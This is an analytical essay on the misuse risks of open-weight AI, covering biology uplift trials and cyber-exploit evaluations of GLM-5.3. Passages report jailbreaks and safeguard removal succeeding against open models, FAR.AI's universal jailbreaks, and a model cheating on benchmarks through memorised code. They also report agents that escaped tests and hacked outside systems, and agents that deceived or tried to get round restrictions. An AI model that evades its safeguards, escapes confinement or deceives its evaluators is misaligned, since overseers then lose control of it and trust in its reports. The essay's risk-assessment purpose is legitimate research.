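Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of practical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

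Participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and received goals but no instructions. Staff scored the samples without knowing which group they came from. The primary endpoint, the main outcome Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

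| Outcome | Internet only (%) | With models (%) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture | 55 | 69 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 16 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 12 | 18 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |
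| Pipetting (a warm-up) | 78 | 82 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |

Five people in the control group completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the model group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's own summary, notes that one or two lucky participants could have reversed that result.

The models helped most with tasks that follow a standard procedure. In molecular cloning, their users submitted a first request for materials sooner but got it right no more often, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture.

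### No effect, or a modest one?

The same trial can support either conclusion, depending on the analysis:

| Analysis | Result with models | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, simple comparison | risk ratio 0.79 | no effect |
| All three core tasks, Bayesian model | risk ratio 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | modest effect |
| Cell culture, everyone assigned | p = 0.059 | no effect, by convention |
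| Cell culture, regular attenders only | p = 0.025 | modest effect |
| The same, corrected for four secondary outcomes | p would have to be below 0.0125 | no effect |
| Time to success in cell culture | about six days sooner, p = 0.02 | modest effect |
| Progress through the tasks | ahead at 21 of 22 steps | modest effect |

The first two rows use the same participants and outcome, but their estimates fall on opposite sides of 1. The simple comparison uses only the nine people who completed all three tasks, while the Bayesian model uses every participant's results on each task. The model assumes that people differ in general skill and that AI help affects the tasks in broadly similar ways, so success in one task informs the estimate for another. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect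 is positive.

That estimate is probably the best single summary, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Its assumption that the tasks are similar is also debatable, given how badly the models did at cloning. In the result for regular attenders, the two groups may not be comparable, because attendance was determined after random assignment. The result on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps aren't independent and nobody reaches the fourth step of a task without passing the third.

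Hong and colleagues replaced the significance test they had planned with one suited to small numbers, and they lowered the standard for success in virus production. They made both changes before learning who had used the models, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour a conclusion. They did not correct the secondary outcomes for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task tests a separate skill.

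Hong and colleagues planned the trial to have a 90% chance of a significant result if success rates were 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Success turned out to be much rarer, which made an effect harder to detect. They calculate that, at the control group's success rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would therefore probably have missed a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%.

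It did rule out the large effect that many people had expected. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the results. Their median predictions were 12% without models and 27% with them, a difference of 15 points. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that AI gave novices no help, or that models of mid-2025 gave them the skills of virologists.

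### Answers, plans and laboratory work

Trials without laboratory work tend to find more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a trial in which 527 participants wrote plans for four kinds of attack. About 140 of the participants worked on biology. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. The model gave no "material uplift" in biology, although experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases they assessed.

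Uplift counted as "material" only if the improvement was significant after a Bonferroni correction and covered at least a tenth of the scale, for both new plans and revised plans. If a model really helped with both, and each comparison had an independent 60% chance of detecting it, both would pass only 36% of the time. The rule is therefore better at avoiding false alarms than at showing that a model is harmless. The model met this standard for material uplift in one other category, radiological attacks, and the developers retrained it and added filters before wider release.

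| What participants produced | Model | Participants | Result compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on a computer | several | novices | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Written plans | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 8 to 10 per group | 2.53 times the score |
| Written plans | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | biologists with PhDs | average score 0.64 instead of 0.37 |
| Written plans | the model in Amazon's trial (2026) | about 140 novices | no "material" uplift |
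| Laboratory work | ChatGPT o1 (2025) | 10 novices | one more success |
| Laboratory work | several, from mid-2025 | 153 novices | no significant uplift in the core tasks |

Anthropic ran the two trials of Claude. The Opus 4 figure comes without a significance test, and with so few people it could easily be far off. The Mythos result was significant, though none of the plans was fully workable. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the pilot with o1, was too small to be conclusive. With five people in each group, the model group would have needed at least four more successes than the control group for a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

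The pattern has two plausible explanations. The first is that laboratory work needs manual skills that a text conversation teaches badly, so help with knowledge removes only one of several obstacles. The second is that laboratory trials are harder to run, and their low success rates hide effects that a quiz with hundreds of answers would reveal. If the first explanation is right, people who already have the manual skills could gain more than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university biology may benefit more because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Laboratory trials with experienced participants would test this, but the published trials used novices.

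### From closed models to open release

Most of these trials lent people a closed model for a limited time, so they did not test what downloaded weights allow, such as modifying the model or using it unmonitored. Applying the results to open release therefore requires further assumptions:

- The open-weight model is about as capable in biology as the closed models tested. The best open-weight models of late 2026 trail the closed ones by only months, so they are probably ahead of the models Hong and colleagues used.
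- Switching off a company's classifiers has the same effect as removing an open-weight model's refusals. It may not, because a model can still refuse through its own training.
- Nobody improves the model. An owner of the weights can fine-tune it on specialist data or connect it to laboratory software, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.
- The people who would misuse the model resemble the participants. A few of them may be better trained, more patient or more skilled at using AI.
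- Eight weeks is long enough. Downloaded weights remain available for years, while users gain experience and other people build better tools around them.
- Skill in the laboratory translates into harm. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

If the first five assumptions fail, the trials have probably understated the risk. If the last fails, they have probably overstated it, because a person who masters the tasks may still be stopped by other obstacles. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues took this into account. They judged that if a later trial showed models raising laboratory success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would only about double, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

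Another difficulty is that nearly all of these trials used the internet as the baseline rather than existing open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception. Before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, the company compared it with Kimi K3, with ten people in each group. The average scores were 0.4 and 6.6, but both medians were zero. Unless scores could be negative, at least six people in each group scored zero, and at most four accounted for the higher average. An existing open-weight model is the right baseline for judging a single release, but this sample is far too small to support a conclusion.

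To measure the effect of openness itself, a trial would need three groups: one with the internet, one with a closed model behind its usual safeguards, and one with an open-weight model whose refusals the researchers had removed. If the two models were equally capable, the difference between the second and third groups would show what the loss of safeguards adds. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, is roughly

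n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. If they were 7% and 12%, n would be about 535, or some 1,600 people in all. An easier task would need fewer. For rates of 55% and 70% the formula gives about 160 per group, but success at an easier task says less about whether someone could cause an outbreak.

The 153-person trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year, according to an essay by one of its authors for METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The essay therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer can then tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. The essay acknowledges that this works only for releases a developer can reverse. For open weights, the evidence has to come before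 release, so a developer would have to either delay release for months or rely on trials of earlier models.

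## What do cyber tests and recorded harms show about open release?

Hacking is easier to study directly than biological weapons, where researchers have to test substitutes for the dangerous task. A tester can let a model attack an isolated copy of a real program and see whether the attack works, and real attacks happen every day. The best-documented case among open-weight models is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

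### GLM-5.3 and the model that Anthropic withheld

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build working exploits on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner didn't intend. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of security testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under the permissive MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. A month later, Anthropic's own researchers compared the two models in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, tabulates the scores:

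| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for known flaws in part of a browser | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

The rates on ExploitBench are 12.2% and 13.7%. Even if all 410 attempts were independent, the difference would have a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points. The results are therefore too imprecise to show a difference between the two models, or to rule out that Mythos Preview succeeds 50% more often. The real uncertainty is larger, because ExploitBench has only 41 tasks and the 410 attempts are presumably ten tries at each.

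On the second test, GLM-5.3 scored 4% while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. This result alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. If each percentage point is one task, GLM-5.3 succeeded on four tasks and GLM-5.2 on none. If the two models were equally able, all four successes would still be GLM-5.3's about 6% of the time.

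Anthropic also has a commercial interest here. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's cheaper ones, and a finding that open release is dangerous supports its own policy. So it matters whether outsiders get similar results.

### A score that rose from 0.61 to 8.34

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same 41 ExploitBench tasks. The benchmark runs the code a model submits and awards 0 to 16 points for what the code achieves. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points at first, well below GLM-5.2. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings in the software that passes information to the model and ran both GLM models again.

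| Model | First settings | Revised settings | Tasks solved at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | not run again | 1 of 41 |

A tester who stopped after the first run would have reported that Z.ai's newer model was worse at hacking than its older one. Capability tests are prone to this kind of error because a low score may only mean that the tester set up the test badly. The institute warns that attackers can change an open-weight model's tools and settings, so failing to find an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it.

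The revised scores are better evidence for a threshold than Anthropic's second test is. Two equally able models would split eight successes this way less than 1% of the time. The lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is less certain, because Opus's score still comes from the original settings.

Other testers got similar scores for GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported about 8.7 points, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported about 9.8. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one attempt. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model released only weeks earlier, shows what GLM-5.3's release added. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is 61% of the maximum, and it had earlier given Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench. If both percentages use the same scale, GLM-5.3 nearly doubled Kimi K3's score.

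GLM-5.3 did less well in longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent steps, and it completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Closed models seem to keep a larger lead in these longer attacks than in single exploits, which are only one step of a break-in.

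Both kinds of test may partly measure memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. ExploitBench's flaws are public, so the model's training data may also have included earlier analyses of them. Memory is still useful to a criminal attacking software that nobody has updated, but a good score based on memory is weak evidence that a model can find new flaws.

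Two other results suggest that GLM-5.3 can do more than remember. One of Anthropic's researchers had it work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision, and it found several previously unknown flaws. The research group Epoch AI got working exploits for six releases of Firefox at about $1,000 each (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The patch gap is the delay before users receive a fix. ExploitBench, by contrast, runs one part of a browser without the protections around it, so a high score doesn't mean a model can take over somebody's computer.

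### Safeguards that did not survive simple tests

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Because they compared a downloadable model with a full service that includes filters, the results help show what a criminal could get from each, but not which model has better refusal training.

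Z.ai had told reporters that it protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. Irregular, which tested the released version, reported no refusals in its 13 scenarios. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. For hacking, GLM-5.3 fits both the compliance claim and the removal claim.

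Outside tests therefore support Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3, but only Anthropic has reported Claude's perfect record. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, ran the closest outside comparison, but it used the previous model, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark.

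Differences in wording probably explain why SaferAI's result seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. A benchmark made of technical tasks would be more like the ten neutrally worded requests, which the model never refused. Wording also matters for Claude's record, since a model that refuses technical tasks from a safety non-profit may also refuse them from a company testing its own network.

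Claude's record also does not extend to closed models in general. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least block those prompts once they know about them.

### How many months behind?

The usual summary of the difference in ability is a lag:

lag on a given day = that day − the day when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score

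The published estimates range from two months to seven.

| Source | Open-weight model | What it measures | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | general ability | release | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | hacking | release | about 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | release | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | long simulated attacks | release | almost 7 months |
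| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | hacking | not stated | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | index of hacking tests | mid-October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general index | release | 64 days |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general index | 3 December | 93 days |

The last two rows show how much the measured lag depends on the end date. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. By early December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

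The choice of end date probably also explains most of the disagreement over how far GLM-5.3 lags. Epoch AI combines results from several hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, counts back from October, about seven weeks after Z.ai published the weights. Counting back from the release date instead gives a lag of roughly five months, close to CAISI's four. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some models' scores rest on only a few tests.

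The measured gap also depends on the kind of task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a smaller number of simulated networks. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI considers the seven-month figure from the networks weaker evidence than the four-month figure from the short tasks, because there were fewer networks and because a model can stall for lack of planning rather than hacking skill.

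In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, so it lagged less in hacking. Raschka's three-month lag in general ability and Epoch AI's six or seven months in hacking suggest the opposite, but those figures are for different models, and Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training data of K3.1 Pro.

AISI says the lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. It should therefore be measured from when defenders first get access to an equally capable closed model, even if the public doesn't, to when the open model's weights become public. By this measure, defenders had a little under five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Someone choosing a model today needs the other figure, the current lag. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* considers a future in which closed models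 are aligned with human interests but open-weight ones are dangerous. The closed models would then have about six months to warn people, prepare and plan a strategy. The essay presents deliberate misuse by people as more troubling.

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. A long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the weaker model can sometimes complete the task.

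### "Would've been fine"

If GLM-5.3 comes close to a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release, its release should have done some damage. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after the weights became public, Nathan Lambert, who studies and builds open models, argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April "would've been fine", by which he meant that there would have been more security incidents, but that risk would have accelerated rather than jumped suddenly. People who warned of disaster had made a testable prediction, and he expected it to prove false.

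Later that month, researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. People began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software, at considerable cost. He still distinguished this from a failure of public infrastructure.

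Some critics told Lambert that AI safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster. He replied with quotations from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", which supports Lambert's claim. Anthropic had written only that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread, which is compatible with what happened in October. Lambert conceded that he should have given more credit to those who had spoken of a new period of instability. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how severe the harm must be for a warning to count as correct.

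Others drew more pessimistic conclusions from the same events. Lambert (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, is a podcast recorded before the revision. Its reading list includes Azeem Azhar's essay "The internet's Wuhan moment" and a comment that the PHP flaw "hasn't caused a disaster yet".

Lambert's original argument had two weaknesses that don't depend on what happened next. One is that 40 days is a short time, since victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. Suppose attacks with GLM-5.3 began on the day of its release and continued at a steady rate, and that each takes two months on average to discover, with the same chance of discovery each day. By 6 October, only about a quarter of the attacks made so far would have been discovered.

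The other weakness is that when GLM-5.3 came out, selected defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for months and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had the model before any of that work. A quiet September after GLM-5.3 is therefore some evidence that a delayed release is tolerable, but much weaker evidence about an immediate one.

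Black October is no better as evidence against open release. People often report flaws to get them fixed, so a rise in disclosures can reflect defenders' work. More capable closed models were also in wide use by then. Lambert mentions the theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of the month but considers it a poor indicator, because thieves were robbing such exchanges long before these models existed.

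### Why incident reports are hard to compare

Counting incidents looks like the obvious way to settle the matter, but a record depends on what somebody noticed:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × chance that somebody detects the incident, identifies the model and reports both

An exploit usually doesn't show whether a model wrote it, or which one. The provider of a closed model can search its logs, trace requests to an account and publish what it finds. Nobody has such logs for a copy of an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two Anthropic reports on hackers who used the company's service, one about an espionage campaign, and expects hackers to do the same kind of work with privately run open-weight models, where no provider can see it.

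Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 200 with open-weight ones. If 30% of the closed-model attacks and 5% of the open-weight attacks are recorded, the record will contain 30 attacks with closed models and 10 with open-weight ones. A reader would conclude that closed models are three times as dangerous, although they were involved in half as many attacks. Nobody knows the true percentages, so nobody can use them to correct the recorded counts.

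Incidents during testing add to the imbalance. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers had all disclosed cases of AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked into outside systems. Several of these cases are known only because a company investigated its own model and published the result. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames such failures on faulty testing environments and suggests that Congress could require companies to report them. Such a requirement would improve the record for closed models, but for open-weight models it would cover the developer's own tests and not what people do with the models they download.

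Attention can bias the record in the other direction. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. Most describe behaviour rather than recorded harm, and the total means little without a similar search for American models.

Investigators can sometimes identify an open-weight model because attackers leave it behind. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers installing such models on cloud systems they had taken over, as 日本時事新聞 notes. This shows that criminals use these models, but not how often or what they would have done without them, so even a confirmed case doesn't by itself measure marginal risk.

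### What defenders gain

The same ability that finds a flaw for an attacker finds it for the people who can fix it. An honest account of harm has to subtract the attacks that defenders prevent:

net change in harm = harm from attacks the release makes possible − harm from attacks it helps defenders prevent

Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The company says 1,097 of them were of medium or high severity and some were about 40 years old. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, and some of these flaws might never have interested an attacker.

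Z.ai argues that open-source programmers and small security teams need such tools as much as the few organisations that a closed developer selects. This is a reasonable objection to Anthropic's approach, since much important software is written by volunteers whom no company has chosen as trusted partners. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the OpenAI breach, after commercial models had refused to help, is the best-known example. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

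Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, according to The Next Web. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about the first months after a release. Over several years the balance could shift toward defenders, because once a flaw is fixed everywhere, no attacker can exploit it, whatever model they use.

Defenders' gains should also be compared with what closed models offer. If a security team could have found the same flaws with a closed model, GLM-5.3 adds only convenience and a lower price. Defenders with Mythos Preview found about four times as many vulnerabilities as Z.ai reported, though they had longer to work. The strongest case for open release therefore rests on the defenders whom closed developers turn away, but nobody has published a count of the attacks those defenders have prevented.

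### Sexual abuse imagery

The answer is clearer for one recorded harm, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Even some defenders of openness, such as Stella Biderman of the open-model research group EleutherAI, see a clear advantage for closed models in preventing these images. The models involved generate images, not text.

The forum study that Kapoor and colleagues graded as complete traced most of the computer-generated material to the open-weight Stable Diffusion models. The study is too old to show how much of this material there is now, but unlike the hacking evidence, it links the harm to the kind of model that produced it. The image is itself the harmful product, so investigators don't have to infer a model's role as they would after a break-in.

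The usual arguments for openness are also weaker for abuse images. Defenders can use a hacking model to fix software before criminals attack it, but generating abuse images does not protect children. The provider of a closed image model can check each request and image and report the user to the police, but nobody can do this for a copy of Stable Diffusion that someone runs at home.

Safety benchmarks contribute little here because making sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, even for a test. Developers can test whether a model refuses, and they can remove sexual images and images of children from the training data so the model never learns to combine them. Neither step affects models that people have already downloaded, so withholding the weights of a new image model would prevent only what that model adds to those already available, such as more realistic pictures or longer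 videos.
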